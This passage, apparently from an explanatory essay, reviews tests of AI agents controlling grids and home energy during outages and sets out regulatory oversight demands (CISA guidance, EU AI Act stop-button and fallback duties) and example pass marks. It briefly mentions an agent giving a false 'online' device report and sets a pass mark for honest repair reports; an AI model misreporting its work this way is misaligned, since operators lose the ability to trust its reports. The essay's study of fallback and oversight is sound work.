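DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a subtler mistake with the revised prompt, which sensibly prohibited charging the car while it was powering the house. The agent kept following this rule after the power returned, so the car stayed uncharged. Only a test that continues through the recovery will catch this failure to leave a degraded mode.

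With the revised prompts, six models also saved more battery but met less critical demand. For Qwen3.8 27B, the battery left at the end rose from 20% to 28%, while the critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez draw the middle of their trapezoid as the mean of three scores: critical demand met, battery left as a share of the 30% reserve, and correct reports of device status. For Qwen, that mean is about 83% with either prompt. The two prompts would therefore look equally good on the graph during the cut, although the revised one left far more critical demand unmet.

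Their measure of preparation rewards an agent for charging as fast as possible after a warning. That is right for one home, but if a storm warning reached a million homes, their cars could add 7,000 megawatts of demand just as the grid was preparing for the storm.

The study doesn't compare the agents with ordinary software. A short program that saved the state of every device each minute and restored it after a power cut might well repair more than the 20% that the weakest model managed. The results are good evidence that agents can fail in these ways, but because all the test runs used a single home design, they are weaker evidence of how often agents would fail in other homes.

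### Which tests took something away from the controller

| Test | What failed | The controller's readings | Its links and tools | Its computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Tian | Power lines | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Sami and colleagues | Power lines | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Rojas and colleagues | Grid equipment and settings | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez | Household power | Devices appeared offline | Contact with devices lost for a time | Intact |

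The three grid studies therefore show how well an undamaged controller handles a damaged grid, which is useful, but they don't show how a damaged controller behaves. Liu and Tian list communication delays and measurement errors among the conditions they have not tested.

The home study goes further, because the agents lost contact with the devices they managed. The researchers simulated the power cut by marking every device offline through the home's messaging system, partly so that the agents would not find traces of the experiment in the logs. But the models kept running, including those in distant data centres. In a real power cut, an agent that uses a remote model also needs a powered router and a working network outside the house.

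Closing this gap would take fairly little work, because the simulators already exist. Researchers could rerun Liu and Tian's 90 episodes with the readings from one substation frozen at the first outage. Repeating this for each of the 14 substations would take 1,260 runs. If the share of episodes with a cascade rose from 7.8% to 15%, the controller would still be far better than no action. If the share rose above 51.1%, the controller would be amplifying failures whenever it lost a substation's data.

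Thapa and colleagues describe the same mismatch in AI security research. Researchers often assume transparent models and controlled conditions, while operators have closed vendor models, old equipment and no convenient time to stop for testing. Thapa and colleagues propose judging whether an AI system stays bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable when data is incomplete and time is short. None of the four experiments above tests all four properties under those conditions.

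### What the authorities ask for

The guidance from CISA and its eight partners, published on 3 December 2025, comes closest to a list of acceptance criteria. Its main demands on operators are these:

- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits.
- Add the AI's new ways of failing to existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.
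- Limit the AI's active control of equipment without a person involved.
- Keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them, and log their inputs and outputs.
- Ask vendors whether the product can work without a constant connection to their cloud, and agree when the operator can switch its AI features off.

The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Models have improved a lot since then, but the fridge and the false "online" message, both from tests almost a year later, are reasons to keep the restriction, at least for small models.

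The guidance is voluntary and puts no numbers on its thresholds. It includes a fictional example of an AI system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. The example sets precise targets for the benefits, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but no target for what should happen when the system loses its data. Operators also need thresholds for the age and plausibility of the inputs, because a reading that has stopped updating can still lead to normal-looking outputs.

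The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

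The stop button is based on the assumption that the system can halt safely. The battery on the hot evening can do so only if another controller takes over. The sensible reading is that pressing the button should start the fallback, and a compliance test should check that it does.

The EU AI Act does not cover every AI controller in infrastructure. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that only decides when to buy cheap energy may not count as a safety component, although its failure could harm the grid.

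These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. A grid operator that buys a controller today can write the requirements of both articles into the contract, but cannot yet rely on the law to enforce them.

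The US standards institute NIST is preparing a profile that adapts its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. One example is an optimisation system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" and alerts its supervisors, which would also satisfy Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems fail obviously. The note is a plan and contains no limits or test methods. NIST has invited operators and vendors to join a group that will comment on the profile, so companies with test results could still influence it.

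### Writing pass marks

Since none of these documents supplies numbers, the operator has to. For the invented substation agent, a set might look like this:

| What to judge | Example pass mark |
|---|---|
| Critical demand | At least 95% served after any single loss, with the hospital always connected |
| Detection | The agent or its monitor notices a lost link within 30 seconds |
| Duration | The fallback can run for 8 hours without the network |
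| Comparison | For each type of loss, customers lose no more energy than with the conventional controller |
| Handover | A person can take control and reduce the load within 15 minutes |
| Honesty of reports | Every repair that the agent reports agrees with a separate measurement |
| Return | Staff on site can restore normal operation without a specialist |

The 15 minutes is how long the transformer can carry its overload, and the 8 hours is how long the substation's battery lasts. A different substation would need different figures, which may be why national agencies have avoided setting any. The agencies could still require every operator to write down its own figures before testing begins. Otherwise, operators may be tempted to look at the results first and then decide they were good enough.

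A prompt change, like a software update, should trigger a rerun of at least the single-loss tests, because the revised prompts in the home study considerably changed the agents' priorities.

### Failures that cross company boundaries

The largest omission is simultaneous failure at several operators. CISA and its partners warn that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, but their advice is for each owner to follow in its own plant. The AI Act likewise places duties on the provider and the user of a particular system. Thapa and colleagues find that existing frameworks also offer operators little guidance on vendor-controlled models, which several operators may share.

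Testing each company's fallback separately can miss a risk that arises when several fallbacks start at once. Suppose four companies in Britain use the same model provider. When it fails, each company's fallback runs pumps, chargers and cooling systems immediately instead of in cheap hours, which raises electricity demand by 600 megawatts. That increase is safe on its own, so each company passes its own test. But together they add 2,400 megawatts within a few minutes, while the British grid standard covers a sudden loss of supply of at most 1,800 megawatts.

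A joint test would block the provider for all four companies at the same time, first in simulation and later in a drill. Someone would need the authority to arrange it, and companies may not want to show their results to each other. The grid operator could still calculate the combined effect if each company told it only how much its demand changes when the AI stops, and how fast.
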